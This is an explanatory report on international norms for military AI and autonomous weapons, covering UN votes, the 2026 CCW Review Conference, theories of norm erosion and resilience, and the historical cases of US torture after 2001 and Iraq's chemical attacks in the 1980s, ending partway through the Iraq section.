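# How unpunished early violations affect emerging norms on military AI

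## Norms, violations and what states have agreed about military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in drone footage, ranking possible targets or steering a munition after its radio link has failed. Governments have discussed limits on it for more than a decade, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva, and have produced principles, declarations and resolutions. States have agreed to less than the vote totals suggest. None of these documents is a treaty, and no institution is responsible for enforcing them. Meanwhile, several armies use the technology in combat. Scholars disagree about what follows when a state breaks a new rule and goes unpunished. Other states may copy the violation, or the rule may survive it.

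### Basic terms

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. The expectation that armies do not use poison gas is both a norm and a treaty obligation. An emerging norm is one that many states have endorsed but that is not yet settled, binding or habitual. An example is the idea that a human must stay responsible for any attack that involves AI.

A violation is conduct that breaks a norm the actor has accepted, or one that most states hold to apply to it. Iraq's use of mustard gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s was a violation on both counts, since Iraq had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare. A violation is unpunished if the violator suffers no material or diplomatic loss large enough to matter to it. An unpunished violation can still draw plenty of criticism, because a government can be condemned at the UN without losing anything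 it values.

Attribution means establishing, to a standard others accept, who carried out an act and that it broke a rule. In 2021, for example, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. Enforcement is any penalty that others impose for a violation, from public blame to sanctions, prosecution or force. In April 2017, the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in response to a sarin attack.

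All these examples concern chemical weapons because the rule against gas can be stated in one short sentence and nearly every government accepts it. No rule on military AI is yet both that simple and that widely accepted.

### Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The legal news service Jurist cites UN guidance with nearly the same wording. In AI-assisted targeting, by contrast, software proposes or ranks targets, and a human then approves them.

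The two are distinct by definition but harder to tell apart in a command post, where an officer may approve every proposal after a glance. The definition of an autonomous weapon also covers guns that warships have carried since the 1980s, which in automatic mode detect and fire at incoming missiles without a sailor choosing each one. Few governments want to give those guns up. Most proposed rules therefore focus on human control, meaning the human judgement that the rule would require over an attack, and states define it differently.

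The distinction also determines which rules apply. The Geneva treaty talks deal only with autonomous weapons, while the broader declarations on military AI cover both kinds of system. A future treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore exclude the targeting software that militaries have reportedly used in Gaza and Iran.

### The law that binds in any case

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, applies whatever the weapon. Three of its rules matter most here.

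- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take all feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, and must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

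These rules bind parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as treaty law, and other states as customary law. In its December 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons.

None of the three rules specifies who or what must choose the target. An AI-directed missile strike on a crowded market may well be unlawful even without a special norm about AI. But if an unsupervised drone picks out and destroys a tank in an empty desert, the strike could satisfy all three rules. A new norm would have to address this second kind of case, which is also where governments disagree most.

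### Declarations that states have signed

The oldest common text is the set of eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in 2019. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should check the legality of new weapons and protect them against hacking and theft. The principles are not legally binding, prohibit no weapon, and do not specify how much human control is enough. They carry weight because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted them, as the CCW's consensus rule required.

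In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have joined it, though not China or Russia. They pledge to review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life, have senior officials oversee the riskiest applications, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. Most of what it covers happens inside defence ministries, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a breach.

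A third set of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Support for these texts has shrunk. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, more than 50 countries endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Some countries joined late. RSIS counted 40 that month, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45.

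The Spanish text contains 20 non-binding principles. Signatories affirm human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing and training. They also agree to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which lets any government decline to share it.

In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Canadian risk analyst Kyle Volpi Hiebert names China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused to sign Pathways to Action. Hiebert also notes that China endorsed the 2023 text but abstained in 2024, while the United States signed in Seoul but not in Spain. That made Pathways to Action the first REAIM document without either of the two largest powers. The signatories still include countries with something to give up, among them Britain, France, Pakistan,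 Türkiye and Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones cause much of the killing.

### Votes in the UN General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on weapons are non-binding recommendations, but they show governments' positions, and no state can block them alone. Each goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full membership.

Austria proposed the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. It passed the committee by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In December the full Assembly adopted it with 166 votes in favour, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution was modest. Its main new step was a round of talks in New York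 in 2025, the first open to all states, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots explained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

The next resolution went a little further by calling on the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The First Committee voted again in the autumn of 2026. Stop Killer Robots reported 163 votes in favour (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), and the commentary channel Legal AF reported five against (*U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE*, 2026).

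The majority has held steady, while the opposition has grown slightly and become more influential. The United States voted for a separate 2024 resolution on military AI in general, but a year later it voted against a similar one, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected that the text risked leading to a global governance regime.

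The 160-odd governments in these totals voted mostly for talks, so the totals don't show that they accept a ban or even a firm requirement of human control. Support falls as the question becomes more specific. During the CCW conference of November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states supporting or open to negotiating one. By September, just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the text then under discussion, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The figures come from forums with different memberships, so they are not strictly comparable, but the decline is clear.

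### The CCW Review Conference of November 2026

A group of government experts under the CCW wrote that text. Since 2023 the group had held a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether the result would be law. Its Dutch chair circulated successive drafts. In early September 2026 the 128 participating countries agreed on a version that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, then had to decide what to do with it.

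Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol. They and their supporters argued that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers the technology and also raised procedural objections. Jurist reports all three positions.

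Under the CCW's consensus rule, a decision passes only if no party objects, so one state can block what 127 others support. The most detailed account of how this affected the talks is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account should be read with that in mind. He reports that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m., the phrase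 had been removed and "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate".

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because states have for the first time told the group to produce an instrument and not just its elements, but any party can still block the result in 2028.

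Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must pursue one outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. That route avoids the veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that join it. Judging by their record so far, the United States and Russia would not join.

### When a first use is hard to classify

Where a rule is vague or not yet accepted, a first use may be a violation, a lawful act or the start of a different norm, depending largely on how other states respond. Suppose a drone loses its radio link over the front, finds an artillery piece by itself and destroys it. The state that launched it can say it kept to the 2019 principles because the commander who sent it up remains responsible. A government that wants a strict rule of human control can call the same strike a violation. A third government, with drones of its own, may note only that the drone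 worked and that there was little objection. If enough armies then do the same and claim the right to do so, the practice can become customary law, the unwritten part of international law.

If the drone hits an ambulance instead, most of the uncertainty about the rule goes away. The humanitarian law rules of distinction and precautions apply, and the dispute is about what the operators knew, what they checked and what the software did. A contested use of AI can therefore break humanitarian law without breaking a norm about AI, or the reverse.

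Whether a state has violated a norm also depends on who has accepted it. The United States, China, Israel and Russia stayed out of the 2026 REAIM text, but staying out did not cancel their endorsement of the 2019 principles. They can still violate the expectation that humans remain responsible for the use of force. It is much harder to say that any of them has violated a requirement of meaningful human control over each attack, because they never accepted one and it is not clear that most states yet think it applies to them.

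## How an unpunished violation can weaken a norm, and why it may not

Lesch (2023) observes in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* that most scholars of international norms now accept that a violation does not weaken a norm by itself. They disagree about what else has to happen for the norm to weaken. Some look at whether anyone punished the violator. Others look at what governments said about the act and whether a court or committee could call it a violation.

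### The case for erosion

The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue in *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012) that a norm begins to erode when states actively break it and nobody sanctions them. In their account, other governments see that the violation went unpunished and imitate it. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's summary of the argument in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013), the norm finally disappears when governments stop describing the new practice as a violation. Panke and Petersohn's examples include the norms against hiring mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning.

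*Norm challenges and norm death* (2016) uses six case studies to examine why some challenged norms die while others only shrink. If the challengers are stronger than the defenders, a precise norm in a changing environment dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new circumstances, while a vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope. The emerging norms on military AI match neither description, since their wording is vague and the technology is changing fast. Unlike the norms in the study, they have also never been strong.

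A state may also obey a norm it values because it fears that breaking the norm would set a precedent and so undermine it. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, and Erik Voeten, a political scientist, built a theory of customary international law on this idea in *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law* (2014).

Earlier theories treated customary law as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating, both lose if both cheat, and the threat of retaliation deters cheating. Verdier and Voeten doubt that retaliation in kind does much to enforce customary rules. If one state harms another's diplomats, the victim could harm diplomats in return, but others might conclude that the rule no longer binds anyone. As Verdier and Voeten (2015) point out in *A Response to Professors Meyer, Ohlin and Lorite Escorihuela*, governments expel diplomats or cut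 ties instead.

### What 121 states did about sovereign immunity

Verdier and Voeten tested their theory on sovereign immunity, the rule that protects a state from lawsuits in other states' courts. The older, absolute version of the rule barred all such lawsuits. The newer, restrictive version allows lawsuits over a state's commercial activities, such as buying cement without paying for it. For *How Does Customary International Law Change?* (2015), they recorded whether and when 121 states switched from the absolute version to the restrictive one.

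Verdier and Voeten found no evidence that states retaliated against those that abandoned the rule of absolute immunity. If retaliation had held the rule in place, other states should have withdrawn immunity from the defectors. Instead, states generally applied one policy to all foreign states, and switched only once. In 1903, for instance, a Belgian court let a company pursue a case against the Netherlands. Dutch courts could have responded by hearing cases against Belgium, but they went on granting absolute immunity to every state for several more decades.

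Trade was a better predictor. States that exported more were less likely to switch, which fits the theory, because an exporting state has more reason to want immunity in foreign courts. A state became more likely to switch as its export destinations switched and as foreign economic activity within its borders grew. Democracy, legal tradition and colonial history did not consistently correlate with switching. According to Verdier and Voeten's 2012 draft of the article, the early defectors were mostly small countries, whose example would influence few others. Governments also justified their decisions by citing what other states had already done.

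These results support only part of the erosion argument. Defection spread from state to state, although the data are observational and trading partners may have been responding to the same commercial pressures. But the old rule lasted for decades without any visible punishment of defectors, so impunity alone did not end it quickly. States also replaced it with another version of immunity rather than going without a rule.

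Verdier and Voeten acknowledge that concern about precedent will not restrain a state that believes its survival is at stake, or one that expects no future benefit from the rule. They also cannot show whether precedent matters more overall than retaliation or reputation.

Several of the states with the most advanced military AI are also among the most powerful, and they are the likely early violators. Other governments watch what they do, so if the theory is right, powerful states that want the norm to survive should be especially careful not to violate it. American and Russian votes against the UN resolutions give some reason to doubt that these states want it to survive.

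### An illustration with hypothetical numbers

A simple model shows why a violation might damage a young norm more than an old one. A state complies as long as its gain from violating the norm is less than p × C, where p is the chance of punishment it believes it faces and C is the loss it would suffer if punished. In this hypothetical example, C is 10.

Five states face a new norm that nobody has yet broken. With no violations to learn from, each reasons as if it had seen five, four of which were punished. Each therefore puts the probability of punishment, p, at 4/5 and the expected penalty for a violation at 8. The five states would gain 7, 6, 5.5, 4.5 and 3 from violating the norm, so all of them comply. Then a state outside the group breaks the norm and goes unpunished. Each of the five now counts six cases, four of them punished, so p falls to 4/6.

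| Unpunished violations so far | Believed chance of punishment (p) | Expected cost (p × 10) | State that violates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 8.0 | None |
| 1 (the outside state) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6.7 | The state that gains 7 |
| 2 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 5.7 | The state that gains 6 |
| 3 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 5.0 | The state that gains 5.5 |
| 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 4.4 | The state that gains 4.5 |
| 5 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4.0 | None |

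One outside violation has led to four more. The state that gains 3 still complies, because the expected cost of violating remains above 3.

For an old norm, each state might reason as if it had seen 50 cases, 40 of which ended in punishment. p again starts at 4/5, but the belief is firmer, so one unpunished violation lowers it only to 40/51, or 0.78. After eight unpunished violations, the expected penalty falls to 6.9, and the state that gains 7 violates the norm too. If that violation also goes unpunished, the expected penalty falls to 6.8, which still deters the state that gains 6.

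If other states instead punish the first of the five to break the young norm, p rises from 4/6 to 5/7 and the expected penalty rises to 7.1, so none of the five then has reason to violate the norm.

The model assumes that states comply only from fear of punishment, but some comply because they think the prohibited act is wrong, and others because they have no use for it. It also leaves out Verdier and Voeten's mechanism, under which the state that gains 7 might hold back if it foresaw that three others would follow. The model counts every violation equally, but a small state may learn from a superpower's impunity only that superpowers go unpunished. It also assumes that everyone sees each violation and agrees that it was a violation.

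Two further assumptions affect the cascade. The first is that the states' gains from violating are close together. Without the states that gain 6 and 5.5, the cascade would stop after one state. The second is that the gains are fixed. In a real war, a state may gain more from violating once its enemy has done so, and the norm could then collapse even if beliefs about punishment did not change.

### The case for resilience

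In 1986 the international relations scholars Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued that a single contrary case does not refute a norm the way it can refute a scientific law. They called norms "counterfactually valid", as quoted by Lesch. A norm can still be a standard for what states ought to do even when some of them do otherwise. To judge a norm's condition, they look at how other states assess a violation and respond to it.

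They used a trade dispute as an example. After the unrest of May 1968, France imposed emergency measures against imports and asked its trading partners for understanding, which they gave even though trade law provided no basis for the measures. Someone who only counted breaches would see this as decay, but the governments involved treated it as an excusable exception. By the same reasoning, a verbal condemnation of a violation matters even if the violator suffers no consequences, because it confirms that other states still accept the norm. Such statements matter much less under the erosion argument.

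Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that norms can survive even high levels of non-compliance. They reexamine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm requiring a declaration of war. In their view, states modified or replaced such norms, or the norms became obsolete. They argue that norms are resilient because each belongs to a larger structure of related norms, and that a norm that seems to be declining sometimes returns in another form.

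Part of this disagreement is about when a norm counts as dead. Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only if it has ceased to exist in any form. By that standard, a norm can survive after states have made an exception for the very conduct it once ruled out, even though it then does little for the people it used to protect. An emerging norm also has fewer connections to other norms than an old one, though the proposed norm of human control draws on the established rules of distinction and precautions.

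Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute between a violator and its critics. In applicatory contestation, a government accepts the norm but denies that it covers the case at hand. Such disputes are normal because nobody can draft a rule that foresees every situation, and they often make the rule more specific. In validity contestation, a government argues that the norm should not bind at all. If that view spreads, states break the norm more often and others stop objecting. Disputes over the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities were mostly about application, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that they tended to strengthen the norm. Disputes over the ban on commercial whaling shifted from its application to its validity, and the ban weakened.

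*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) later reached a similar conclusion from six cases, but only if disputes over how to apply a norm do not become permanent. In the four modern cases, whether governments went on to attack a norm's validity depended on whether they saw international institutions as procedurally fair. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the relative power of the challengers mattered.

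Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over how to apply a norm when it is abstract and requires states to do something rather than refrain from it. A norm of human control is abstract and requires action, so governments could argue for years about whether a particular weapon satisfies it without any of them rejecting it. The dispute could become permanent unless someone settles it.

### Institutions that turn violations into clearer rules

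Lesch studies the courts and expert committees that settle such arguments. These bodies establish the facts, decide whether the facts amount to a violation, and record their reasoning. Later treaties and official interpretations can draw on that record, so a violation can leave the rule clearer than before.

A case against Greece, for example, made the rule against torture clearer even though it did not bring the Greek government into line. After the military seized power there in 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights. The commission heard witnesses, visited Greece and found in 1969 that the regime practised torture. Greece left the Council of Europe before the other members could expel it. To reach its finding, the commission had to define torture, which no international institution had done before. Its definition shaped a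 UN declaration in 1975 and the Convention against Torture in 1984.

Institutions can also weaken a norm. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that five British interrogation techniques used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman treatment but not torture. Israel and the United States later cited that ruling to defend similar methods. The UN Committee against Torture rejected their arguments. In 2008 it issued General Comment No. 2, a non-binding interpretation under which the ban on torture covers any territory a state controls and allows no exception for terrorism.

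This whole account depends on a body with the authority to judge violations, and military AI has none. Lesch notes that governments and institutions have struggled to establish targeted killing as a violation, and compares this with the debates over autonomous weapons. Lesch thinks clear findings would help to develop rules on both.

### The test case of US torture after 2001

Scholars disagree about whether American torture after the attacks of September 11, 2001, weakened the norm against torture. Ryder McKeown argued in 2009 that the norm was dying. *How Norms Die*, a 2014 article on torture and assassination in American security policy, is more cautious about declaring a norm dead, because a norm can lie dormant and then return. Percy and Sandholtz believe the norm survived, and Lesch believes the UN committee's response reinforced it.

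The most detailed evidence comes from *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019). From late 2001 to early 2009, the CIA ran a secret programme of kidnapping, detention and torture that held at least 119 prisoners. Forty foreign governments and Hong Kong actively took part. The Bush administration said publicly that it did not torture, while its lawyers defined torture very narrowly and argued that the president could authorise it despite the law.

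These arguments are hard to classify in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms. A government that denies committing torture seems to accept the ban and dispute only its application, and some earlier scholars read the American position that way. Schmidt and Sikkink argue instead that, because the ban permits no exceptions, secretly claiming one attacked the norm itself. They call this covert validity contestation.

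The United States did face some consequences for the violation. Dutch worries about what would happen to prisoners delayed a troop deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. Finland delayed an extradition treaty until 2007. In 2009, an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in absentia over the kidnapping of a terrorism suspect in Milan. But Congress had granted officials retroactive immunity, and the Obama administration, which ended the practice, did not seek to hold anyone accountable for it. For a country as powerful as the United States, these consequences were small enough to call the violation largely unpunished.

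The treaties against torture show little sign of damage. No state withdrew from the three main ones, and more than forty joined the UN convention after 2000. Ten of the new members refused to recognise the competence of the committee that monitors it, a higher proportion than before. But 26 countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the convention, which few had done before 2000.

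Schmidt and Sikkink measured practice with a dataset that scores torture in 202 countries from 0 to 2, based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Most of the rise in the average score between 1981 and 2011 came before 1990, and the average stayed roughly flat after 2000. If American impunity had led to worldwide imitation, the average should have risen. But the scale is coarse, and a state already at 2 could not score higher even if its use of torture increased.

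Before 2001, the forty active participants' average torture scores did not differ significantly from those of other countries. Afterwards, their scores rose relative to the rest. Schmidt and Sikkink think it unlikely that closer scrutiny explains part of the increase, because European investigators exposed European governments in particular, while the jump in 2006 and 2007 came almost entirely from countries outside Europe.

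The Gambia's case shows how a government that takes part in a violation could later imitate it. In 2002 it allowed American officials to take two men out of the country. Four years later, after an alleged coup attempt, it detained at least 28 people in secret and tortured some of them. When an American official raised the matter, the speaker of the Gambian parliament compared the country's policies to those at Guantanamo Bay. Sudan did not participate in the same way, but a European Union official said that it had borrowed the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions. Such statements show that governments found the precedent useful as an excuse, but the abuse might have happened without it. In The Gambia, the alleged coup attempt was also a motive.

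Democracies reacted differently, and the prospect of punishment seems to have been one reason. In 2004 an Irish official warned that Ireland might be in violation of the torture conventions if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport. Other European officials worried about courts and voters at home. *Partners in Crime*, Schmidt and Sikkink's 2018 study of the CIA programme, found that human rights practices did not worsen even in the democracies among the forty participants. Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that the expectation of enforcement protected the norm, and that writing it into law was not enough.

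The torture case therefore supports a limited version of the erosion argument. The violation did not spread everywhere, but practice worsened among governments that had taken part, especially where officials had little reason to fear a court. The ban was old, precise and legally binding when the United States broke it. The emerging norms on military AI are none of these things, so the torture case is a weak basis for optimism about them.

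How strong a norm appears also depends on what researchers measure. A norm may look healthy if they count treaty members, but not if they examine how prisoners are treated in The Gambia. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review of the field, finds that scholars have often reached competing conclusions because they used different concepts of a norm's strength.

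### Norms that grow out of practice

All of these arguments start with an existing norm that someone breaks, but with military AI, the practice may come before the norm. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, criticise other scholars for assuming that norms emerge mainly from open debate. They argue that armed forces also create norms as they develop, test and use weapons, mostly out of public view.

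Some researchers distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well in an organisation. A procedural norm can change the meaning of a fundamental one. For example, an air force might require a human to approve every target, then find that quick approvals help it to strike before targets move. If its officers come to treat ten seconds as the normal time for a decision, "human control" will come to mean ten seconds of attention, even though no one has rejected the principle and the air force does not believe it has violated it.

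Bode and Huelss offer a theory and a research programme, so their article does not show how often this happens. If they are right, a search for violations and punishments will miss some of the ways a norm weakens. Silence from other states would then matter even without an agreed rule, because it would let a working practice become the standard. They warn that such standards may make it harder for states to agree on binding rules.

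### Four questions for each case

The theories make different predictions, and four questions help to test them against particular events.

1. Was the rule clear, and had the state accepted it? It also matters whether the state attacked the rule itself or only denied that it applied.

2. Was the violation established? Other governments can punish an act, or learn from its going unpunished, only if they know about it. With AI there may be doubt both about who carried out an attack and about what the software did.

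3. Who answered, and at what cost to the violator? Condemnation may preserve a norm by confirming that others still accept it, while the erosion argument requires a penalty that the violator notices. How large a penalty would deter the next violation is a harder problem.

4. What did the violator and others do next, and does the record link this to the response or to something else? A second violation after an unpunished first one fits the erosion argument, but it proves little by itself. The violator may have acted from military need and would perhaps have done the same under sanctions. Stronger evidence would be a government that cited the precedent, officials who discussed the likely penalty beforehand, or a change in behaviour soon after a penalty while the military situation stayed the same.

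## Iraq's chemical attacks, 1983–1988

The ban on poison gas, like the ban on torture, was long established when Iraq broke it. Iraq kept using gas for five years and faced very little punishment, although UN experts repeatedly confirmed the attacks. If impunity weakens norms, the ban should have weakened as a result.

### The Geneva Protocol and Ethiopia

After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco explains in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the Protocol did not stop states from stockpiling or transferring such weapons, and that many signed with heavy reservations. A common reservation let a state use gas against an enemy that had used it first, so for many members the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. It provided for no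 inspectors or penalties.

Italy was a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and attacked soldiers and civilians with mustard gas from the air. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they excluded oil. The League added no sanctions in response to the gas attacks, and it lifted the existing ones in July 1936, after Italy had won. Tezcür and Horschig trace reactions to gas attacks from the colonial wars of that period onwards and argue that the response has always depended on who the victims were.

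The ban on using gas in war partly survived Italy's unpunished use of it in Ethiopia. In the Second World War, the European powers largely refrained from using gas on each other's troops, when each side could have retaliated with gas. Japan used it in China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

### Five years of attacks

Iran had joined the Protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (1984), so a clear rule bound both countries when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. The invasion soon stalled. In June 1981 Iraq set up a secret chemical weapons programme, Project 922, to offset Iran's advantage in manpower, according to the UN weapons inspectors' account in UNMOVIC's *Compendium*. The programme used a state pesticide company as cover.

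*Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (CIA, 2004) contains the fullest list of attacks. It presents the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. The list covers only selected attacks, and its casualty figures include the injured. The table shows these figures alongside Iraq's declared output of mustard gas and the Security Council's response.

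| Year | Casualties in listed attacks (CIA) | Declared mustard output, tonnes (UNMOVIC) | Security Council response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | About 3,000 | 150 | None |
| 1984 | About 2,600 | 240 | Statement that does not name Iraq as the user |
| 1985 | 3,000 | 350 | Statement that does not name Iraq as the user |
| 1986 | 8,000–10,000 in February, thousands more in December | 350 | Statement that names Iraqi forces |
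| 1987 | 8,000 | 899 | Statement that names Iraqi forces |
| 1988 | Thousands, no total given | 494 | Two resolutions that do not name Iraq as the user |

These figures are rough. The list gives 3,000 casualties for an attack at Panjwin in autumn 1983, while the CIA's declassified assessment *Iran-Iraq* (1986) puts that November's casualties at several hundred. UNMOVIC could not verify the production figures and thought Iraq could have made much more.

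Iran complained to the UN in November 1983. In March 1984, the Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran for six days. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) describes how they examined about forty patients and had liquid drawn from an unexploded bomb in the war zone. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified the liquid as mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs. A second liquid, which Iranian soldiers said came from an attack on 17 March, was tabun, a nerve agent. According to the 1986 CIA assessment, no army had used a nerve agent in a conventional battle before.

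The specialists had to determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons and, if so, what type. They did not name Iraq in their conclusions, although Iranian witnesses had described Iraqi aircraft. The Security Council did not name Iraq either when it condemned the attacks on 30 March. In 1985 a UN doctor confirmed mustard injuries among Iranian soldiers in European hospitals, and the Council's members said they were "appalled", again without saying who was responsible.

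The UN attributed the attacks to Iraq in March 1986, more than two years after Iran's first complaint, when the Secretary-General reported after another mission that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons. The Council's members condemned the Iraqi forces for acting "in clear violation of the Geneva Protocol". Iraq's foreign minister replied by warning against concentrating on "secondary issues". *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations, 2002) quotes these exchanges. Iran was a party to the dispute, but the passages come from UN documents.

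The attacks then spread to civilians. In 1987, the specialists saw a four-year-old girl with mustard gas injuries in a Tehran hospital less than two hours before she died.

The deadliest attack on civilians came in March 1988, when Iraqi aircraft bombed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian forces had just taken. Iran reported about 5,000 dead and more than 7,000 injured. The Secretary-General sent one medical specialist and no weapons experts. The specialist confirmed that patients in Iran, many of them civilians, had chemical injuries, but could not establish who had caused them. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* recounts that some American sources blamed Iran for most of the deaths. But in the Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003, Iraqi intelligence made no attempt to blame Iran for Halabja, according to the Wilson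 Center's *Part III*, an article based on those records.

In May 1988 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 612, which condemned the use of chemical weapons and told both sides to refrain from it. By July, a UN mission found that attacks on Iranian forces had become more intense and more frequent. In Resolution 620, adopted on 26 August, six days after the ceasefire, the Council promised to consider measures against any future use, but it imposed none for the attacks of the previous five years.

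Iraq later declared that it had used almost 19,500 chemical bombs, more than 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 rockets. They delivered about 1,800 tons of mustard and the nerve agents tabun (140 tons) and sarin (over 600 tons). Casualty estimates vary widely. The Dupuy Institute's *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War (7)* (2018) gives a possible total of 45,000 Iranian military casualties. It also cites one estimate of 5,000 soldiers killed and an Iranian official's claim that 25,000 were "martyred", which may not mean killed. About 100,000 Iranians were exposed to the weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Part II*.

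Iraq never argued that the ban should not exist. At first it suggested Iran was fabricating evidence. In 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted the attacks but said Iran had used chemical weapons first. This argument was applicatory contestation, a dispute over how a rule applies, because many governments accepted retaliation as an exception to the ban. Judging by Iraq's military intelligence files, his claim was untrue. They list only four Iranian uses of gas before April 1987, all of them tear gas and the earliest in 1983.

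### Why governments that knew did little

The United States had better and earlier information than the UN. By November 1983, American officials had intelligence that Iraq was using chemical weapons "almost daily", according to declassified records that Battle (2003) collected in *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein*. The administration had decided only to monitor the programme, citing American neutrality in the war, the need to protect its sources, and the low chance of achieving anything.

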